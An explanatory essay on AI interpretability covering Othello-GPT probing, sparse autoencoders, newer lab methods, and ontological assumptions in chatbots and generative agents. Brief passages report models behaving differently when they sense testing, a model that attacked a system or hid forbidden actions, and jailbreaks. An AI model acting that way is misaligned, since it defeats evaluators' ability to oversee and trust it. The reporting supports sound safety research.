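In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a clue from a single neuron, which was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Relative to the player about to move, these are the same pattern. Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both worked well, and their weights were nearly opposite.

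In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore relabelled the squares as "mine" for a disc of the player about to move and "yours" for a disc of the opponent. With these labels, linear probes worked on all turns together. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same in a network of the same size that they trained themselves. The table compares their linear results with the accuracy of Li and colleagues' non-linear probes.

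| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Non-linear, black/white/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

At every layer, the simple probe with the new labels did better than the flexible probe with the old ones.

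A little algebra explains the difference. Let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. For an occupied square, let $o$ be $+1$ if the disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and let the colour $c$ be $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Then $c=t\,o$:

| Turn $t$ | Ownership $o$ | Colour $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black, $+1$ | Mine, $+1$ | Black, $+1$ |
| Black, $+1$ | Yours, $-1$ | White, $-1$ |
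| White, $-1$ | Mine, $+1$ | White, $-1$ |
| White, $-1$ | Yours, $-1$ | Black, $+1$ |

Suppose the network's activity contains $t$ and $o$ but not their product. A linear probe computes $at+bo+d$ and answers "black" when the result is positive. To get the two black rows right, it needs

$$a+b+d>0\quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+d>0$$

and adding these gives $d>0$. To get the two white rows right, it needs

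$$a-b+d<0\quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+d<0$$

which gives $d<0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. When the four cases are equally common, the standard training objective for such a probe is lowest with $a$, $b$ and $d$ all at zero, so the trained probe can only guess the colour.

This also explains the 75% figure. Averaged over a game, about 47% of the squares are empty, and a linear probe can detect those because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. If the probe is no better than chance at identifying the colour of the other 53%, its accuracy is $0.47+0.53/2\approx0.74$.

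A non-linear probe can calculate the missing product, because

$$t\,o=|t+o|-1$$

for all four rows of the table. An absolute value takes only two of the simple units in Li and colleagues' probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the general worry that a non-linear probe may have computed the board when the network had not. In this case the probe probably did only the last step, converting ownership into colour. The difficult part is keeping track of which discs the players have turned over, and the success of the linear probe with the new labels shows that the network had already done that.

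The new labels also made the network easier to control. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activity at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per board, about as good as the 0.12 from the older, more complicated method, compared with 2.72 when they left the activity unchanged. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors.

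### Why ownership suits the task

Ownership is the more convenient description for predicting legal moves. A player can move to square $q$ if it is empty and if, in at least one of the eight directions $d$, there is a run of one or more opposing discs with one of the player's own at the end:

$$\text{legal}(q)=\text{empty}(q)\wedge\bigvee_{d}\bigvee_{k\ge1}\big[\text{yours}(q+d)\wedge\cdots\wedge\text{yours}(q+kd)\wedge\text{mine}(q+(k+1)d)\big]$$

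Black and white don't appear in the formula. Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is would leave the legal moves unchanged. With the old labels, a program needs to combine the board with the turn before applying the rule.

People watching a game of Othello have good reason to describe the discs as black or white, since a disc keeps its colour until it is flipped, while whether it belongs to the player about to move changes every turn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares what researchers found inside Othello-GPT to a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of a game in progress. If the seeds stood for "mine" and "yours", someone who read them as black and white would find the grid correct on one player's turns and reversed on the other's.

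Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In their example, a neuron's activity is the square of the distance between two objects, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. A researcher would call this representation non-linear when probing for distance and linear when probing for squared distance.

A probe's score also needs a suitable baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared Othello probes with a simple program that records who placed each disc but never flips any. With black and white labels, that program gets 80% of the squares right, so the linear probe's 74% is no evidence that the network tracks the flips. With the new labels, the same kind of program gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%. By Garg's unrounded figures, the probe closes 92% of the gap between the program's score and a perfect one.

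### Evidence that the network has a board

The interventions are stronger evidence than any of these scores. Hazineh and colleagues trained a very small, one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from it, but changing that information did not have the expected effect on the network's predictions. In their eight-layer network, changes had the most effect in the middle layers and none in the last two, where the probe was close to its highest accuracy.

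Two studies from 2025 support the idea that these networks learn a board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that short rules about the board accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer (numbered 5 in the paper, counting from 0). One such rule is that a certain square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "yours", and the one after that is "mine". This rule is one of the bracketed terms in the formula for a legal move.

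They then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For squares away from the centre, this cut the probability of the move to less than 1% of its previous value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. But the move usually kept more than 1% of its probability, so the network must have other ways to compute that it is legal.

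Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. After training on all of the about 20 million random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3 to 6%. They also looked for a linear mapping to align one model's internal activity with another's. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%, which Yuan and Søgaard take as strong evidence that the models had learned the same board.

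This second result is weaker than it looks. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared were trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, their top predictions were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so the models did not share both an accurate board and a correct application of the rules. Two models could also have similar activity because both encode the move number or which squares are occupied.

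### Enough of the board to know the legal moves

The main evidence on the other side comes from Vafa and colleagues, who applied their inductive bias probe to Othello as well as to orbits. The inputs were short openings and the state was the board, so R-IB measures whether openings that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and D-IB measures whether openings that lead to different boards get different predictions. The last two columns split D-IB by whether the two boards have the same legal moves.

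| Network | R-IB, untrained → trained | D-IB, untrained → trained | Trained D-IB, same legal moves | Trained D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

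The trained transformer predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time, yet training on Othello had not improved its R-IB and had lowered its D-IB. All five trained networks were worse at telling two boards apart when the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, many of the predicted boards contained errors but still had exactly the right legal moves. They write that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to calculate those moves.

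The choice of labels can't explain this result, because the test depends only on whether two boards are the same, and relabeling "black" as "mine" doesn't change that.

The training objective offers a better explanation, as it did for the walks along a line of five positions. In a random game, each of the $n$ legal moves is equally likely to come next. If the network gives move $m$ the probability $p(m)$, its expected penalty is

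$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}}\log p(m)$$

This is smallest when every legal move gets the probability $1/n$. The board affects the penalty only through its set of legal moves, so two boards with the same set have the same ideal prediction.

In Othello on a strip of four squares, one position could be empty, yours, mine, mine, and another could be empty, yours, mine, yours. The only legal move in both is to the first square. A network that represented the two positions identically would predict the next legal move just as well, but its representation would not show which player has more discs.

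In a full game, a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal now may affect which are legal later. A transformer can go back to the list of moves at each turn, so it doesn't need to keep every detail of the board in its current activity. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because an RNN also grouped boards by their legal moves, and an RNN has to carry forward everything it will need.

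Experiments by Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the training data affect which squares matter for a network's predictions. They trained one network on random games, and its prediction of a move depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal. They trained another on about 140,000 championship games, in which players choose good moves, and its predictions also depended on many other squares.

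### How the two findings fit together

Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't show that the networks lack information about the rest of the board. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the transformer to answer questions about the whole board. Pre-training it on Othello raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half. A network that had kept only information about which moves were legal could hardly have improved so much.

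The inductive bias test also covered only a small part of the game, because all the openings were at most ten moves long and came from different ways of reaching one board position. The untrained transformer scored at least as well as the trained one on both measures, although it had never received a game of Othello. A model's score on this test is therefore not clear evidence of whether it represents the board.

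The two sets of findings are compatible, as were the findings about forces in the orbit experiment. A network can represent nearly the whole board and still generalize mainly according to which moves are legal, because it was trained to predict those.

Even for predicting moves, Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the board information late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors per board instead of 1.99. The network probably uses several methods at once.

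Some researchers describe Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics" instead of a world model. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the exact rule for a legal move is itself a long list of simple patterns joined by "or". A network with a neuron for every pattern would apply the rules of Othello correctly. Whether the list is complete matters more, and Singh and colleagues' short rules leave over half of the neurons in that layer unexplained.

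### From a board game to language models

The relabelling shows that when researchers evaluate an AI system, a probe can fail because of the labels they chose. Two correct descriptions of the same board gave accuracies of about 75% and over 99%. Researchers could find the better labels because Othello has known rules and few sensible ways to describe a square. If a probe fails to find, say, honesty in a language model, they have no such rules to help them work out better labels.

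Othello-GPT also shows that a network can learn a detailed representation of a hidden state from sequences alone, but not that large language models do so. Nanda points out that in Othello the board contains everything needed to find the legal moves, which is rarely true of anything in language. Othello-GPT also appears to use about 128 of the 512 dimensions of its activity for the board, two per square. A language model has far more to represent, and it may do better with simple shortcuts. In chess, for example, a model could locate a piece by looking up the last move that mentioned it, without representing the whole board.

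Language models therefore need to be tested directly, and the results so far are mixed. Garg re-examined a study that used linear probes to read the locations of named places from Llama-2, a language model from Meta. For places around the world, a baseline that used only the letters in each name reached an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the probes achieved 63 to 77% of the possible improvement over that score. For places in New York City, the baseline reached 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 for the small version of Llama-2 and 0.36 for the large one. Those scores could come entirely from borough names and street numbers, without any map of the city.

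## Sparse autoencoders: tools that assume what a concept looks like

In Othello, unsuitable labels were enough to make a simple probe fail, and nobody could write down every label worth trying on a language model. A sparse autoencoder reduces the guesswork by turning a model's internal activity into a list of thousands or millions of candidate concepts, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for.

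Such a list could help with safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay that filters can't stop every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its developers forbid), because people discover jailbreaks only by trying them. Someone who could look inside the model might block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. The need to look inside models has also become more pressing in 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

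### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Researchers first tried to interpret individual neurons, the units that help compute these numbers, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers.

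A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are numbers in the activity, and rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few of them:

$$z=g(W^{\mathsf T}x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_d$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, which researchers call features. The list $z$ gives each feature's strength, and the function $g$ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the standard version, training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make this quantity small across many tokens:

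$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy of the activation. The second penalizes large strengths, which encourages the network to use few features.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, $x=(1.2,\,1.6)$, and that the dictionary has three features: "bridge" at $(1,0)$, "San Francisco" at $(0,1)$ and "Golden Gate Bridge" at $(0.6,\,0.8)$. There are two simple ways to rebuild $x$ exactly:

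$$1.2\,(1,0)+1.6\,(0,1)=(1.2,\,1.6)\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2.0\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.2,\,1.6)$$

The penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first and $2.0\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single feature. The language model's activity is the same in both cases. The preference for one specific concept over two general ones comes from the penalty, which the autoencoder's designers chose.

The method relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which treats each concept as a direction with a strength, which is zero when the concept is absent, and an activation as the sum of the concepts present. To name a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are therefore interpreting a set of examples,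 since a direction by itself doesn't specify a concept.

### What each encoder can separate

The function $g$ comes in several types, and researchers have often treated the choice as a matter of engineering. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that it also determines which concepts an autoencoder can find. Write $v=W^{\mathsf T}x+b_e$ for the scores before $g$ acts on them. The common types of $g$ are built from projections, which replace $v$ with the nearest point in some allowed set $\mathcal S$:

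$$\Pi_{\mathcal S}(v)=\arg\min_{\pi\in\mathcal S}\|\pi-v\|^2$$

For ReLU, $\mathcal S$ contains every list without negative numbers, so negative scores become zero. TopK also allows at most $k$ positive numbers in a list, so it keeps only the $k$ highest scores. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which sets every score below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows how each function changes the scores $(2.0,\,1.2,\,-0.5)$.

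| Encoder | Result | Where a feature is active | Concepts it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $(2.0,\,1.2,\,0)$ | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat cut separates each from the rest |
| JumpReLU, $\theta=1.5$ | $(2.0,\,0,\,0)$ | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat cut separates each from the rest |
| TopK, $k=1$ | $(2.0,\,0,\,0)$ | In a group of pyramid-shaped regions | They lie at different angles and have equally many dimensions |

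A ReLU feature is active when $w_i\cdot x+b_i>0$, which describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues work out exactly when this is enough. Let $C$ be the activations that belong to a concept and $N$ all the others. One ReLU feature can separate them if and only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(N)}=\varnothing$$

On a flat page, $\mathrm{Conv}$ is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a group of points, and the bar adds the edge of that area. The band around $C$ must not overlap the band around the other points. Researchers can capture more concepts by combining several features and counting the concept as present only when all of them are active. Then only $C$ needs a band, which must not enclose or touch any of the other points. A concept shaped like a ring with another concept in the middle doesn't meet even this weaker condition, however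 large the dictionary is.

### Known concepts that went missing

To test the theory, Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders on data whose concepts they knew. One data set consisted of six clusters of points on a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the centre and alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from it. No straight line separates an inner cluster from all three outer ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features got a perfect F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 for an inner one. A feature scores exactly 0.5 if it is active for every point in the target cluster and in two others of the same size, because it misses none of the target but only a third of the points it picks out belong to it. TopK did fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster.

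Another data set had five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of features, $k$, for all five. It explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a setting that suited the simplest concept lost most of the detail in the others. The other encoders used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

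Hindupur and colleagues also built an alternative, SpaDE, which treats each feature as a point $W_i$ in the space of activations and measures the squared distance from $x$ to that point. It then projects the negated distances onto the lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

$$z=\Pi_{\Delta}\big(-\lambda\,d\big),\qquad d_i=\|x-W_i\|^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of those lists, and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly activation is concentrated on the nearest features. With $\lambda=1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A feature can therefore be active in a small region instead of everywhere beyond a boundary, and the number of active features can vary.

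SpaDE scored 1 on both inner and outer clusters, but round clusters are ideal for a method that measures distance from a point, so the tests on trained networks are better evidence. In a test using pictures from ten ImageNet classes and activity from DINOv2, one of Meta's self-supervised image models, SpaDE's best features matched the classes more closely than the other encoders' did. They matched four classes perfectly, including French horn and gas pump. But the test compared the features with ImageNet's noun labels, so it cannot show whether DINOv2 itself divides pictures up that way.

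Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting a tool to the data and don't claim that it is best for every purpose. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the researchers studied only mutually exclusive concepts. Because the concepts' strengths add up to 1, any strength given to a second concept leaves less for the first. That seems awkward for a sentence that is fully French and fully about the Golden Gate Bridge.

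### A week is a circle

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values form a continuous range or a cycle. They gave Llama 3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a colour, a temperature or a year, and plotted the model's activity at layer 19. The days formed a loop, and the colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, arranged by hue and lightness. Mathematicians call smooth shapes like these *manifolds*, though Bhalla and colleagues say their use of the word is "partly convention" and partly hope.

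The sentences were chosen to differ in one respect, which made a tidy shape quite likely, so a second test matters more. When the researchers gradually moved the activity from the average for one value to the average for another, such as Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly. The model's output therefore depends on where the activity lies along the shape.

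An autoencoder tends to break up such a shape, as a simplified week shows. The seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1,0)$ and Tuesday at about $(0.62,\,0.78)$. Four features that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every day, with strengths that add up to about 1.4 for Tuesday and 1.27 for the average day. With a separate feature for each day, the total is always 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven features, just as it favoured "Golden Gate Bridge". A researcher then sees a list of seven features, with nothing to show that they form a cycle.

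Bhalla and colleagues use *capture* to mean that a small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole shape, and *shattering* to mean that each feature covers a separate part of it. *Dilution* is in between, with many features that overlap and are partly redundant. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's activity, at several sizes and levels of sparsity, and kept those that explained at least 85% of its variation. For each shape, they selected the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the growing group reconstructed it. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which is a sign of dilution.

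Most of the autoencoders represented years with one feature for each final digit, active every ten years, along with features that carried information about the decade. The combination identifies a year, but no single feature corresponds to a position in time.

A curve can be cut in many equally good places, which may also explain why two autoencoders trained on the same activity, from different random starting points, can learn quite different features. Strengthening one feature can also push the activity off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any day, whereas moving along the curve would have changed Wednesday into Thursday.

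Their remedy is to put the pieces back together afterwards. Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and $-1$ when it isn't. They fit a formula from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of active features:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two features are active together more often than the rest of the formula would predict, and a negative one means less often. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are rarely active at once, so their $J_{ij}$ should be strongly negative, which suggests that they belong to the same shape. Grouping features whose $J_{ij}$ is far from zero recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed one that nobody had looked for, which represented how uncertain a scientific measurement was.

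Simply grouping features that point in similar directions did not work, although the comparison covered only colours, days and temperature, with three features for each. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround and want future tools to look for whole shapes from the start.

### The case for an imperfect dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues partly defend sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that rebuilds the activity accurately must have kept the shape of the week, even if it has spread that shape over many features. Anyone who examines those features as a group can still find it.

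Adjusting a feature can also change what a model does. In 2024, when researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. Other researchers have used features to find and remove bias in a classifier. Not every feature has a clear effect on behaviour, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes using a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether it will have one.

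Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with an example from safety testing, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Its good behaviour there might therefore not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals related to this suspicion and found that the model misbehaved more often, which they could learn without a complete list of the model's concepts.

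*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simpler tools would do as well by comparing probes trained on an autoencoder's features with simpler methods that did not use them. The features seemed to help with finding misleading correlations, spotting poor data sets and classifying text from several tokens at once, but simple methods achieved similar results on all three. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that early results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

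Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take little compute. These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use autoencoders to detect harm. They are less damaging to the method's original purpose, because a probe needs labelled examples of harmful intent, while an autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to label.

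### What the laboratories did next

The DeepMind team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses specific safety problems and judges methods by whether they help with those problems.

Anthropic kept using the autoencoders. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar change of direction. The Anthropic team used to aim mainly to decompose models into interpretable parts and explain how those parts interact. It now puts most of its effort into work that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model attacked a computer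 system or tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. A description could read "somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday", which no single entry in a list of days can express.

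In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was probably being tested but had not written so. The method assumes that words can convey what matters in an activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed well but does not directly reward true ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

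Other researchers have gone back to single neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence for superposition. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these positive and negative halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A later technical paper from the company Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that short descriptions can predict when neurons are active.

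If this is right, dictionaries would be much less necessary, but the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". That could count as one job that grew or as several. A more practical difficulty is that the explanation of a single prediction may be very long even if each neuron is easy to describe. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

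### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor searches a model's dictionary for a feature that means "deceive the user" and finds none. The model may lack the concept, or the concept may lie inside a ring of others, where a ReLU feature can't isolate it. The autoencoder may also have spread the concept over forty features with unhelpful names. Retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point might even produce the missing feature. Trying several types of encoder, along with probes trained on examples of deception, would make a negative result more convincing, but a concept that every method's assumptions rule out would still go unnoticed.

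A model may also contain knowledge even when it fails to answer questions about it. Some developers train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons in these models and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

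Claims that a model does contain a concept are easier to support, because researchers can test them by changing the feature, but the feature's name can still be wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely in answers to two questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would think it had two unrelated jobs, although it has the same effect on the output in both.

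## Chatbots: what counts as a tree or a person

Anyone can examine a chatbot's defaults by asking it for something and noting what it leaves out. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) began by asking GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. The picture showed a lone trunk with branches spread evenly in a half-circle and no roots. Haghighi had pictured a tree with roots, so she added that she was from Iran. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), this produced a tree with stereotypical Iranian patterns in a desert, still without roots. Roots appeared only when she began the prompt with "everything in the world is connected".

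Most research on bias in chatbots concerns values, such as whether a model treats groups of people fairly. A critic concerned with values could object that the first picture ignored Iranian landscapes or techniques such as Souzandouzi needlework. Haghighi and colleagues instead ask where a tree stops. A botanist might include the fungi that exchange minerals with its roots, and so register the tree (in Brian Cantwell Smith's sense) differently from someone who counts only what is above ground. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could be fair to every group and still never suggest that a community might heal together. Haghighi and colleagues use the term *ontological harm* for the long-term damage from such limits on what people can think or talk about.

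The pictures are weak evidence of how a model represents trees. Roots are mostly underground, so ordinary photographs leave them out too, and an expert on fungi might well draw a tree without them. It is also unclear which part of the system left out the roots. Until March 2025, ChatGPT normally rewrote picture requests and passed them to a separate image model, DALL-E 3.

### Fourteen questions

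The team also put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard (now Gemini), asking each chatbot each question once. They had developed the questions in a long exchange with GPT-3.5 and kept the ones they found most revealing.

When asked "What is a human?", all four chatbots described a biological individual. Bard's answer included a warning that no definition is universally accepted. Asked what defines a human, GPT-3.5 listed walking on two legs, making tools and advanced thinking. Some answers added cultural or social descriptions, but Haghighi and colleagues treat these as different views of the same separate organism. The alternatives they have in mind include seeing a person as part of a web of relationships, or as a partnership between a body and its gut microbes. Bard described humans as interconnected only after a further prompt about non-Western philosophies.

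The researchers also asked the chatbots what views someone might form after memorizing all of a chatbot's training text. None of the four answers mentioned a non-Western philosophy. When the researchers asked for some, Bard gave specific examples, including Taoism and the Maori concept of whakapapa (roughly, genealogy). GPT-4 listed Buddhism separately but grouped all Indigenous philosophies together, and GPT-3.5 grouped all African philosophies together.

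Haghighi and colleagues analysed the answers using four "orientations", each of which is a question to ask about a system.

| Orientation | Question | Example from the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Is there room for more than one account of reality? | Every definition of a human started from a biological individual |
| Groundedness | Are the accounts specific, as people live them? | "African ontologies" is vague, but Bard and GPT-4 also named Asase Yaa, Mother Earth in Akan cosmology |
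| Liveliness | Can the accounts change? | Bard described its own assumptions as "fluid and adaptable" |
| Enactment | Does the system do what it describes? | Bard's answer said that definitions differ, then gave definitions with the same starting point |

A chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence of how it works. Bard wrote that its internal model of the world adjusts as it meets new data, but talking to a chatbot of this kind does not retrain it. The chatbots' definitions of a human are better evidence, because for those the researchers were examining the answers themselves. But chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one answer per question can't show how often a model gives a particular definition. Haghighi and colleagues say they did not attempt an audit, although Stanford HAI calls their work "a systematic analysis". An audit would ask current models each question hundreds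 of times, in several languages, and have people who didn't know the hypothesis classify the answers.

### Twenty-five characters in a small town

Their second analysis concerns software built on a language model. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters run by GPT-3.5. Each character starts as a paragraph of text. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, likes helping people and loves his family. Haghighi and colleagues object that this reduces a person to a job, some traits and some relationships, and that with so little information, the model will rely on stereotypes linked to names. Something similar happened to a character called Adam Smith, whose neighbour described him as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

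The software stores everything that a character notices as sentences. To decide what the character does next, it retrieves the memories with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}=\text{recency}+\text{importance}+\text{relevance}$$

The software rescales recency, relevance and importance to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every hour since the software last retrieved the memory, to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to the current situation. GPT-3.5 rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

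This design treats a person as the owner of a private store of events ranked by importance. Haghighi and colleagues ask who decided that a break-up matters more than breakfast, and point out that the store has no place for dreams or visions, which many cultures consider important. They attribute the ranking mainly to the language model, but the designers' prompt already gave brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or college acceptance as examples of a 10.

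A character "reflects" when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which takes 76 events rated 2 or 19 rated 8. The model then receives the latest 100 memories, proposes three questions about them, retrieves memories relevant to each and writes general conclusions. Haghighi and colleagues consider "reflection" a misleading name for summarizing text, and suggest that a group could reflect together, or in a ceremony. The procedure did help, though. Without it, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, whom he often passed in the dormitory but hardly knew, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

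The model plans a character's day by dividing it into five to eight parts, then into hours, then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. This assumes that people live by the clock and decide in advance, though some organize their time around dusk or the tides. Park and colleagues used plans because, without one, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Characters could also change their plans in response to events.

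Haghighi and colleagues add that a character's identity is fixed, so that even a kitchen fire could not change the opening paragraph. The paragraph does stay the same, but the character is less fixed because new memories accumulate alongside it. Others gave Isabella, who runs the café, so many suggestions, including a Shakespeare reading, that she eventually described herself as very interested in literature.

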